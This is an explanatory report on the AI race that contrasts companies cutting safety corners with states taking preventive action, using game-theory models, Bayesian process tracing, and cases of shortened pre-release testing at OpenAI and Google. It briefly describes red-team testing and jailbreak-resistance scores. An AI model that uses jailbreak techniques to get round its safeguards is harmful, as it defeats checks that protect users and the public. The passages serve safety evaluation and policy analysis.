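# Safety Corner-Cutting and Preventive Action in the AI Race: What the Evidence Shows

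## What are the two explanations of danger in the AI race?

The AI race is the competition among companies, and between the United States and China, to be the first to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Many people who study the race think it makes AI more dangerous than it would be if one careful group built it without rivals. They give two reasons. The first is about safety. A competitor that hurries keeps the gain from speed while everyone shares the risk of a catastrophe, so each takes less care than all of them together would want. The second is about power. A competitor that expects to fall behind may try to stop its rival while it still can, by sabotage, by cutting off its supplies or, as a last resort, by war.

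The safety and power explanations are based on nearly opposite fears. In the safety explanation, the trouble is that somebody's AI fails, while in the power explanation it starts because a rival's AI looks likely to succeed. Speakers and writers often treat the two as one, understandably, because both start from rivalry and end in disaster.

### Who is racing, and for what

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. In *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.*, Chan and Castillo (2026) named the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasted three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones.

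The AI gap between the US and China has narrowed. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance difference between their best models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper and the figure depends on the choice of test, but American coverage also reports a narrowing gap. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, attributed part of China's progress to efficiency and reported that US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models.

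The companies' finances show how much they hope to gain. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described a leaked share prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly looking for at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Most of that money, if it comes, will go to the companies' owners and staff, while the catastrophic risk falls on them and on several billion people who own no shares.

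The prize for a government is harder to quantify. It includes economic growth, military strength and leverage over countries that depend on its technology. According to Basu, President Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warned that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid lagging behind a rival. The safety explanation can therefore apply to states as well as companies. A company could also, in principle, act against a rival it fears.

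### Free-riding on safety

A competitor free-rides on safety when it spends less on safety than would be best for all, because it keeps the gain from speed but shares the risk with everyone. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), every company then invests less in safety than it would prefer to, and the companies take on more danger while their relative positions hardly change.

Corner-cutting means reductions in testing, safeguards or commitments that an outsider can observe, whatever their cause. A company might drop a safety test because a rival is about to launch a product, because the test had stopped finding problems, or because its managers never believed in the danger. All three are corner-cutting, but the company is free-riding only if it drops the test to gain an advantage while putting everyone at risk.

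The best-known model of free-riding in AI comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and µ, then chooses how careful to be, from s = 0 (no precautions) to s = 1 (total safety). A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' care makes no difference.

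Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ is how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, a team can gain very little by skimping on precautions.

In one case, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. If one team trims its care by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and a win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. Its own AI also becomes more dangerous by ε, but that only matters if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance at s =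 µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

The one-in-n is the important part. A team discounts the danger it adds by the chance that somebody else will win, and the more teams there are, the bigger the discount. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill, and for teams that know everyone's. With full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

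| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the danger in every row. Extra knowledge raises it too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. This happens because a team that knows it is weak has a motive to gamble. And when every team's skill is public, the leader cuts precautions until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to undercut it, so the leader takes very little care in a close race.

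Adding teams makes the race safer if teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team rarely comes first in a large field. When enmity is low and skill matters little (a low µ), making every team's skill public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Lower enmity, by contrast, never makes the race more dangerous.

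In *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams choose their level of care only once, knowing a rival's position makes the race more dangerous. Later models suggest that this knowledge is useful if teams can react to what the others do next. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. If the firms can instead hide their progress until release, mutual restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. AI companies release new models every few months and watch each other closely, so the assumption of a single choice looks weaker than the assumption that firms can keep adjusting.

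### A game with two companies

A smaller example shows the same incentive. Two companies, A and B, each choose to be careful or hasty. The winner gets 100 if no catastrophe occurs. If both companies make the same choice, each wins half the time. A hasty company beats a careful one 90% of the time. Each hasty company adds an independent 20% chance of a catastrophe, in which case each company loses 100.

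If both companies are careful, there is no catastrophe and each expects half of 100, or 50. If only A is hasty, the race ends safely 80% of the time. A's expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 52, and B's is 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. If both are hasty, the chance of a safe finish falls to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and each expects 0.64 × 50 − 0.36 × 100 = −4. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

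| | B careful | B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 50, 50 | −12, 52 |
| **A hasty** | 52, −12 | −4, −4 |

If B is careful, A gets 52 by hurrying and 50 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets −4 by hurrying and −12 by being careful. A does better by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both companies therefore hurry and get −4 each, when they could have had 50 each by both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

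If A hurries while B is careful, A's payoff rises from 50 to 52. Hurrying raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, which would be worth 40 if there were no danger. But the danger A creates reduces the two companies' combined payoff by 60, of which A loses 38 and B loses 22. A hurries because its gain of 40 exceeds its own loss of 38. It would not hurry if it had to bear the whole loss of 60, or if hurrying did not improve its chance of winning. Free-riding therefore requires both that a company can gain at its rival's expense and that the rival bears part of the loss from the danger.

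Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure the effects of the contest for the prize and the shared hazard in a much richer model. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top human experts in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, but they would take 69 months under a common rule limiting how much computing power they may put into capability research. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than ninety percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, though that share drops if the danger at full speed is lower or if Gan removes the shared hazard first. The inputs are scenario assumptions, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which Gan took from another group's worked example. The months and percentages are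 therefore illustrative, but the broader finding is that neither the contest for the prize nor the shared hazard alone makes companies go as fast as the two do together.

Some writers go further and argue that the shared catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to race at all. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss from a catastrophe cancels out when a competitor compares racing with waiting, so even an enormous loss does not lead anyone to wait. In the two-company game, the loss doesn't fully cancel out, because A's own haste makes the catastrophe more likely. A therefore counts part of the loss, and haste beats care by only two points against a careful rival. If the catastrophe took 120 points from each company instead of 100, A would do slightly better to match a careful rival, and care could become stable.

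Whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs, and people disagree about those. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accepted that the race to human-level AI is a prisoner's dilemma on the racers' own view of the stakes, but argued that this view is wrong. They argued that racing brings more risk and a smaller prize than its supporters think, and makes opponents more likely to race too, so racing is against the racer's own interest.

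In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Their choices depended on the opponent's previous move and on who was ahead, and participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. An idealised game is very different from decision-making in a real company. Still, neither the prisoner's dilemma nor a simple taste for risk would predict this pattern, since in the two-company game each company does better by rushing regardless of who is ahead.

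### Preventive action

Being behind also matters in the power explanation, but there the competitor acts against its rival instead of skimping on its own precautions. An actor takes preventive action while it still has the advantage, to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It takes pre-emptive action against an attack it believes to be imminent. A state that bombs a half-built weapons factory acts preventively, while a state that strikes an army already massing at its border acts pre-emptively. Writers on AI often use "pre-emptive" for both, and economists use "pre-emption" to mean reaching a market before a competitor.

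The standard account of preventive war comes from the political scientist James Fearon, whose *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) begins with a puzzle. War harms both sides, so there should always be some deal that both would prefer to fighting. A rival's growth does not by itself explain why a declining state fights. The rising state wants to avoid war while it is still weak, so it has reason to offer its rival enough concessions to prevent one, and the puzzle is why it doesn't.

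Fearon explains the failure to reach a deal as a commitment problem, in which the rising state cannot credibly promise to keep the deal once it has grown stronger. A power shift is an expected change in what each side could win by fighting. After the shift, the rising state can demand better terms, and no world government exists to hold it to the old ones.

The argument fits into two stages. Let the present be worth 1 and the future F. A declining state that fights now wins all of it with probability p1, at a cost of c, so war now is worth p1(1 + F) − c. If the state waits, the most it can get in the present is 1, the whole of what is at stake today. Later its chance of winning a war falls to p2. The rival, now strong enough to set the terms, has no reason to leave it more than it could get by fighting at that point, which is p2F − c, or nothing at all if that figure is below zero. The declining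 state therefore attacks if

p1(1 + F) − c > 1 + max(0, p2F − c).

Suppose F = 10, and the state's chance of winning is about to drop from 0.6 to 0.1. If war costs 1, fighting now is worth 0.6 × 11 − 1 = 5.6. Peace is worth at most 1, because fighting later would bring 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so the state attacks. If war costs 8, fighting now is worth −1.4 and peace is still worth up to 1, so the state holds back. The break-even cost is 5.6.

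Without the power shift, the state has no reason to fight. If its chance of winning stays at 0.6 and the cost of war is 1, peace can be worth up to 6, more than the 5.6 from war. The two states' interests conflict as much as before and the cost of war is the same, but peace no longer depends on the weaker party keeping its promise after its strength changes.

Even with the shift, both states would prefer some deals to war. Each state would lose 1 by fighting, so the rising state can expect 0.4 × 11 − 1 = 3.4 from a war today. If it let the declining state have the present and half the future, the declining state would get 6 and the rising state 5, more than each would get from fighting. But both can foresee that when the future arrives, the declining state would gain nothing by fighting for its half, so the rising state can take it.

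The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. Fearon stressed that it need not expect anyone to attack it. It also need not misread the rival or think it wicked. In the model, each side fully knows the other's motives and strength, so better intelligence would not help.

Robert Powell, another political scientist, extended the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) to any two parties that divide a stream of benefits over time, cannot bind themselves to future divisions, and can each use some costly form of power to lock in a share. The temporarily weak party can offer its opponent all of the present benefits, but it can credibly promise only the future benefits that it could not later win by force. If these are together worth less than the share the opponent can lock in today, the opponent uses its power. Bargaining therefore breaks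 down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

This gives the declining state more than it gets in the two-stage example, where the risen rival leaves it only what it could get by fighting. On Powell's terms, the rival would keep only the 8 it could win by fighting later (0.9 × 10 − 1), and peace would be worth up to 3 to the declining state, still well short of 5.6.

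In Fearon's version, which runs over endless periods, a fairly small shift in the odds of winning is enough to cause war if the states care a lot about the future, because a war does its damage once while the benefits continue forever. Powell thought it more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction d of what the two sides are fighting over. Patient states then fight when the shift exceeds d/(1 − d). If war destroys a tenth of the benefits, the shift must exceed about 11 percentage points. If it destroys three tenths, the threshold is about 43 points, and if it destroys half, no shift is large enough. A preventive attack thus requires a fast-rising rival and a way to stop it without also ruining the attacker.

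The same condition in Powell's framework also covers coups, civil wars and legislators entrenching a policy so that their successors cannot undo it. In each case, a party can lock something in now but will not be able to later. Writers on AI have since applied this reasoning to rival AI programmes.

Fearon treated pre-emptive war separately, using the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. For states, peace stops being self-enforcing when striking first improves a side's odds by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Powell pointed out that this too is a power shift, since a state that keeps talking lets its opponent strike first. The shift is immediate for the gunslinger, whereas a declining state worries about the next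 decade.

Fearon judged that preventive motives have historically been more common than pre-emptive ones, and gave the example of 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for being left alone, but a stronger Russia would have had every reason to push harder there, so the promise would not have been worth proposing. The Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, and the preventive motive made them more willing to risk that it would not. Fearon did not claim that this motive caused the war by itself. In other cases too, the preventive motive is probably best treated as something that makes leaders accept dangers they would otherwise avoid.

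### Why the remedies differ

The remedy for free-riding is enforced shared standards. In the two-company game, a fine of more than 8 on any hasty company would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. Both companies should welcome the fine, because it would move them from −4 each to 50 each without either paying it. But someone has to be able to detect haste and collect the fine from both. If A only pledges to be careful and keeps its word while B stays hasty, A gets −12 and B gets 52.

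Gan's model produces a similar result. When one company adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry becomes much less safe than it would if the same rule applied to everyone. Gan was therefore doubtful about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties or limit on speed. In the model, audits can lower the risk somewhat, but each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

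A safety standard would not reassure a state that expects to fall behind, because it makes the rival's AI less likely to fail, and the declining state fears a rival whose AI works. The declining state needs a credible promise about how the rival will use its future power. In the two-stage example with a war cost of 1, guaranteeing it more than 46% of the future would prevent the attack, and the rising state would gladly do so if it could bind itself. Fearon noted that a rising state can even have an incentive to hand over or limit the sources of its new strength. European powers once did something like this when a state that had gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains, which weakened their reason to attack it. The rising state has to make the concession before power shifts, or through an arrangement it cannot later undo, because afterwards the declining state cannot enforce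 the promise.

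## What would each explanation lead us to observe?

Free-riding and preventive action call for different remedies, so it matters which is at work, but both are easy to fit to events afterwards. If a company cuts its safety tests, a believer in free-riding can cite the cut as evidence, and if it keeps them, the believer can say that its rivals weren't pressing hard enough. In *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera warned against theories that every possible event seems to confirm. An explanation needs predictions that could turn out false and a clear statement of when it applies.

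### What free-riding predicts for companies

A company that delays a model for extra testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If companies give in to this pressure, we would expect them to cut safety work when a rival is close and restore it when the pressure eases.

The pressure to cut corners depends on how much a company gains by being first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that latecomers can have the advantage, since they can copy the leader's research and wait for the market and the law to become clearer. Companies then gain less from speed and from skimping on safety. A company far ahead of its nearest rival also has less reason to hurry. Corner-cutting should therefore be most common among close rivals in markets where being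 first is valuable.

Free-riding should also affect some kinds of safety work more than others. Customers harmed by a faulty product may stop buying it or sue, but other people it harms have less influence over the company. Askell and colleagues gave the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people inside. We would expect a free-riding AI company to cut its tests for catastrophic misuse before its tests for wrong answers, because its customers would notice the wrong answers first.

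A free-riding company would prefer that all companies take care rather than none, so it should say that it would do more if its rivals did, and it should support rules that bind every company. Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition in 2018, and Askell and colleagues explained that safeguards may not pay for themselves unless the law requires them. Microsoft's call fits free-riding, but a large company may also welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Opposition to common rules would be more informative, because every company in a prisoner's dilemma gains from a well-enforced one. A company that opposes such a rule either distrusts the regulator or isn't in a prisoner's dilemma.

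*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* supports only part of this. Participants tended to follow an opponent's unsafe choices, but the risk from an unsafe choice fell only on the participant who made it, so the experiment doesn't show free-riding. The researchers had preregistered predictions that participants would be more careful when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% instead of 60%, and that each participant's taste for risk would predict their choices. The data from 338 participants supported neither prediction. The researchers found the response to opponents in a later, exploratory analysis, so it needs a new test.

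A company might also cut its tests for reasons that have little to do with rivals:

- **Faster automated tests.** Software may run in days the checks that used to take people weeks. The time falls, but the number of checks and the problems they catch do not, and the change comes whether or not a rival is about to launch.
- **Ordinary product deadlines.** A promised delivery date can squeeze testing even at a company with no competitors. It should squeeze all the tests, including those that protect customers.
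- **A sincere belief that the risk is low.** Managers who believe this would skip the tests even if they had no rivals, and would see no point in a law that made everyone run them.

These accounts can overlap with free-riding. A company may choose its launch date because of a rival's, and managers in a hurry may find it easy to believe that their product is safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability and the benefits of reliable systems can offset competitive pressure, so its effect on safety has to be shown in each setting. An investigator may have to ask whether free-riding was the main reason a company cut corners, since it will rarely be the only one.

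### What preventive logic predicts for states

If a state is acting preventively, its measures should get stronger as its expected lead shrinks. An investigator should therefore compare the date of each measure with what officials believed about the gap at the time.

If the motive is prevention, we would also expect the state to target its rival's future strength. Burdette and Demelash asked in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves or to deny them to their rivals. A state could want the advantages for itself even if its lead were growing, so an effort to deny them to a rising rival is better evidence of prevention. The likely targets are chip-making machines, computing power and skilled staff, because these determine what the rival can build in five years.

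Finally, we should see the state accept some losses, such as lower sales for its own companies, to avoid a larger loss of power later. A measure that enriches domestic companies is weak evidence for this explanation, because the government might have wanted it anyway.

War is harder to use as a test than less destructive measures such as export controls, which restrict foreign sales of AI chips and chip-making machines. As in Powell's model, states may stay at peace just because war would be too destructive. Deterrence also makes the test harder to use. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses a proposal called "mutually assured AI malfunction", under which rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance. If the threat worked, no state would make such a bid, so there would be no sabotage to observe.

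Governments have other reasons to restrict a rival's technology:

- **Denial of military uses.** A government that wants to keep chips out of a rival's weapons should concentrate on military buyers and let ordinary companies buy. Its policy should depend on what the rival's army does with the chips, and not on who leads in AI.
- **Trade protection.** A government that wants to protect domestic producers should mainly restrict imports. It should be reluctant to ban exports that its own companies profit from.
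- **Bargaining leverage.** A government that wants something to trade should offer to lift the restrictions in return for an unrelated concession, such as purchases of farm goods. A state worried about its rival's growth should refuse that bargain.

Denying military uses is the hardest of these explanations to tell apart from prevention. The same chip can train a chatbot or a targeting system, so a government that can't check what buyers do with chips may block every buyer.

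States can free-ride too. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* treated the race between states as the same kind of game that the two companies played. We would expect governments in that position to loosen safety rules when a foreign rival gains on them, and to say they would keep the rules if the rival did the same. A company could act preventively by denying a rising competitor access to its models or by lobbying for rules that keep chips from that competitor.

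### How much a piece of evidence should count

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Multiplying the odds held before the observation by this ratio gives the updated odds. The numbers below are invented to show the method, starting from even odds between free-riding and the competing accounts.

Suppose we start out 50% confident that a company is free-riding, and that shorter testing is 80% likely if it is and 50% likely under the competing accounts. Observing shorter testing then multiplies the odds of free-riding by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which raises our confidence to 62%. Suppose also that a company text naming rivals as the reason for shorter testing is 60% likely under free-riding and 10% likely otherwise. That ratio is 6, so the text alone would raise our confidence from 50% to 86%. If the two observations are independent,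 their ratios multiply to 9.6, and seeing both raises our confidence to 91%.

Independence here means that, under each explanation, seeing one observation does not change the chance of seeing the other. This may well be false, because a company that cut its tests for some other reason might look for a respectable excuse and blame its rivals 30% of the time instead of 10%. The text would then be only twice as likely under free-riding, and the two observations together would give 76%. For this reason, in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) advised treating the evidence as "this source stated X" and not as X itself. We then have to ask how likely the source would be to state X if X were untrue.

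The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who initially gave free-riding a 20% chance would reach 71% after the two independent observations, not 91%. Fairfield and Charman suggested calling evidence decisive when it favours an explanation by about 1,000 to 1, which is far more than the 9.6 to 1 here.

They also recommended comparing an explanation with each of its named rivals separately. The 50% for shorter testing could be an average of 80% for faster automated tests, 50% for product deadlines and 20% for a belief that risk is low, since a company with that belief may never have tested for long. Shorter testing would then not help an investigator choose between free-riding and automation, and the investigator would have to find out whether the company still ran the same checks.

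### Evidence that rules out an explanation, and evidence that nearly proves it

Process tracing is a method of explaining a single event using evidence from within it. Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test for such evidence, and *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out what passing or failing each one means for the rival explanations.

An explanation must pass a hoop test to survive, but gains little by passing. For example, the claim that managers cut testing to stay ahead fails if they did not think any rival could overtake them. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing one does little to weaken it. An internal memo that gives a rival's launch as the reason for dropping a test would show free-riding in this way, though many free-riding companies would never write one. Some evidence, such as complete minutes of the decision, could settle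 the matter either way, which Van Evera called a doubly decisive test. Most evidence is only a straw in the wind, which shifts belief a little.

The table gives invented probabilities for each kind of test, again starting from even odds.

| Observation | Chance under free-riding | Chance under competing accounts | Belief in free-riding if observed | If looked for and absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
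| Shorter testing (straw in the wind) | 80% | 50% | 62% | 29% |
| Managers feared a rival would overtake them (hoop) | 98% | 60% | 62% | 5% |
| Internal memo giving a rival's launch as the reason (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Complete minutes showing managers trading shared danger for speed (doubly decisive) | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

The four labels help investigators decide what to look for, since ruling out free-riding requires different documents from proving it. Fairfield and Charman considered the labels unnecessary, rightly noting that evidence varies by degree and that the likelihood ratio already measures its strength.

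*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". This wording shows that OpenAI recognised the danger of competition, but it is far from proof that competition caused any particular cut to safety work.

The preventive-action explanation passes its hoop test only if officials expected their lead to shrink. A smoking gun would be a record showing that they chose a measure because they believed they would soon be too weak to impose it. A public speech about national security is much weaker evidence, because a government seeking trade protection or bargaining leverage could give the same speech.

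### What companies and states can do, and what outsiders can see

Companies cannot wage war, and most governments do not train frontier models. We will therefore tend to find companies cutting corners and governments trying to hold back rivals, even if both have the same motives. Companies do not bomb rivals' data centres, but this is no evidence against preventive motives, because we would not expect them to under any explanation. It is more informative to compare the options each actor has. A company can choose between testing less and cutting off a competitor, and a government can choose between relaxing its own safety rules and restricting a rival's supplies.

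Secrecy distorts the evidence because it can hide both harmful acts and restraint. A saboteur may make an attack look like an accident, and a company that skips a test has no reason to announce it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warned that countries may sign safety agreements while continuing development in classified programmes. But a company may also quietly delay a model, and a government may consider an attack, reject it and keep the papers classified for decades. A count of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how often companies and governments cut corners, attack or hold back.

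Secrecy weakens the evidence from finding nothing more than it weakens the evidence from finding something. Suppose outsiders see only one in ten of the company texts from the earlier example. Their chance of finding one that names rivals falls from 60% to 6% under free-riding, and from 10% to 1% under the competing accounts, so finding one still favours free-riding by 6 to 1. Finding no such text would lower belief in free-riding from 50% to 31% if they could read everything, but only to 49% if they could read one text in ten. These figures assume that all texts are equally likely to leak. If embarrassing ones leak more often, finding one is weaker evidence too.

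### Predictions for companies and states

| Actor | Account | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Free-riding | Cuts when rivals are close, mainly in tests for shared dangers; offers to do more if others do; support for binding rules | The same cuts with no rival near; opposition to a fair, enforced common rule |
| Company | Faster automated tests | Less time, but the same checks and as many problems caught | Fewer checks or more missed problems |
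| Company | Ordinary product deadlines | Cuts to all kinds of tests before a fixed date | A launch date that moves with a rival's |
| Company | Sincere belief that risk is low | Little testing even without rivals; no interest in common rules | Private warnings from the same managers |
| Company | Preventive action | A leader denies a rising competitor models, chips or staff | Equal treatment of rising and fading competitors |
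| State | Preventive action | Tougher measures as the lead shrinks, aimed at future strength and costly to the state itself | Easing as the rival catches up; exemptions for what it needs most to grow |
| State | Denial of military uses | Restrictions on military buyers, whatever the size of the lead | Bans on plainly civilian uses that officials can check |
| State | Trade protection | Import barriers and help for domestic producers | Export bans that domestic producers oppose |
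| State | Bargaining leverage | Restrictions lifted in return for unrelated concessions | Refusal of generous offers |
| State | Free-riding | Looser safety rules as a foreign rival gains; support for an enforceable treaty | The same loosening with no foreign rival near |

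## Have AI companies cut safety testing to release models sooner?

A frontier AI company normally does pre-deployment testing, which means checking a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before releasing it. Testers may ask the model how to make a virus spread more easily, or try to trick it into answering questions it should refuse. Some testers work for the company and others for outside groups.

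### The Financial Times report

In April 2025, when OpenAI was about to release o3, a model designed to reason through hard problems, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper spoke to eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) says they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally have taken several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says some of the newer testing periods were shorter than a week. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, got six months of testing.

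The length of testing matters because some dangers take time to find. Testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months, as JikGuard also reported, so a tester with a week could easily have missed them.

The sources also objected to what OpenAI was testing. OpenAI had promised to test customised versions of its models, for example by training a model further on virology data to find out how dangerous a determined user could make it. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, included such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who praised the promise but said the public deserved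 to know if OpenAI was not keeping it.

OpenAI also ran some tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model that the company is still improving. A former technical employee called it bad practice to release a different model from the one evaluated. Later training can add an ability or weaken a safeguard, and a test on the earlier version would not reveal the change.

The sources said OpenAI's motive was to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One person who was testing o3 gave a slightly different reason: "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." That reason is about as consistent with an ordinary product deadline as with a race between companies.

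OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It pointed out that no standard required tests of customised versions, and said it followed best practice and documented what it did. Johannes Heidecke, the head of its safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's newly updated safety framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the update had ended pre-release tests for political persuasion.

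Testers' on-the-record accounts partly support the anonymous ones. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects testing times from testers' reports and from system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's safety tests. An AI model did most of the collecting and the blogger checked only some entries, so individual figures may be wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with an early version of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. But METR worked on o3 and a smaller related model for about three weeks, or 15 days by OpenAI's count, so at least one outside group had more than "just days" with o3, the model in the story.

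The eight accounts are good evidence that testing time shrank, because people who test a model know how long they had. Testers are less likely to know how many automated checks the company ran in the meantime, or why its managers chose the launch date, so their accounts are much weaker evidence of why testing time shrank.

### GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shortened its tests of GPT-4o, the model that was to power ChatGPT, to meet a May launch date set by its leaders. Three people said that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. The company invited staff to a launch party before those tests had begun. The testers finished in one week, despite complaints from employees, most of whom expected the model to pass.

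That week was only part of the testing. Outside experts had been testing unfinished versions of GPT-4o since early March, about two and a half months before the launch, according to the system card that miclchen quotes. OpenAI compressed the tests for catastrophic risk, which are the ones a free-riding company would be expected to cut first. But a more innocent explanation is that the final tests need a nearly final model, so any delay in training leaves less time for them if the launch date stays fixed.

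OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future. A member of the testing team said a week had been enough but called the timing "squeezed". He also described a fallback plan agreed with senior managers in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The plan let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed, so the rush looks less reckless than the party invitations suggest. However, the plan would not protect against dangers that a week of testing would miss.

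OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing is consistent with the companies competing for attention, but the Post's sources did not say that OpenAI chose the date because of the conference.

The other two cases involve missing documents. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate one because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). A month later, when the model reached ChatGPT, OpenAI published some safety scores. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 for resistance to jailbreaks written by people (a jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards), but only 0.23 on a harder academic test, where the smaller GPT-4o-mini did better. Developers had already been building products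 on GPT-4.1 for a month, and the lower score would have been useful to them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available.

Late or missing safety reports do not prove that OpenAI or Google skipped a test. OpenAI excused itself by calling its model "not a frontier model", which was reasonable because it was about to release the more capable o3. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", which was harder to defend because it was Google's best model and the public could already use it.

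### How long outside testers had in 2026

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that testers often got much less time, such as one week for each of two Claude models. They argued that one to three weeks is enough for testers to find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but usually not enough to design new tests, build the software that helps a model show its full ability, or repeat a test that went wrong.

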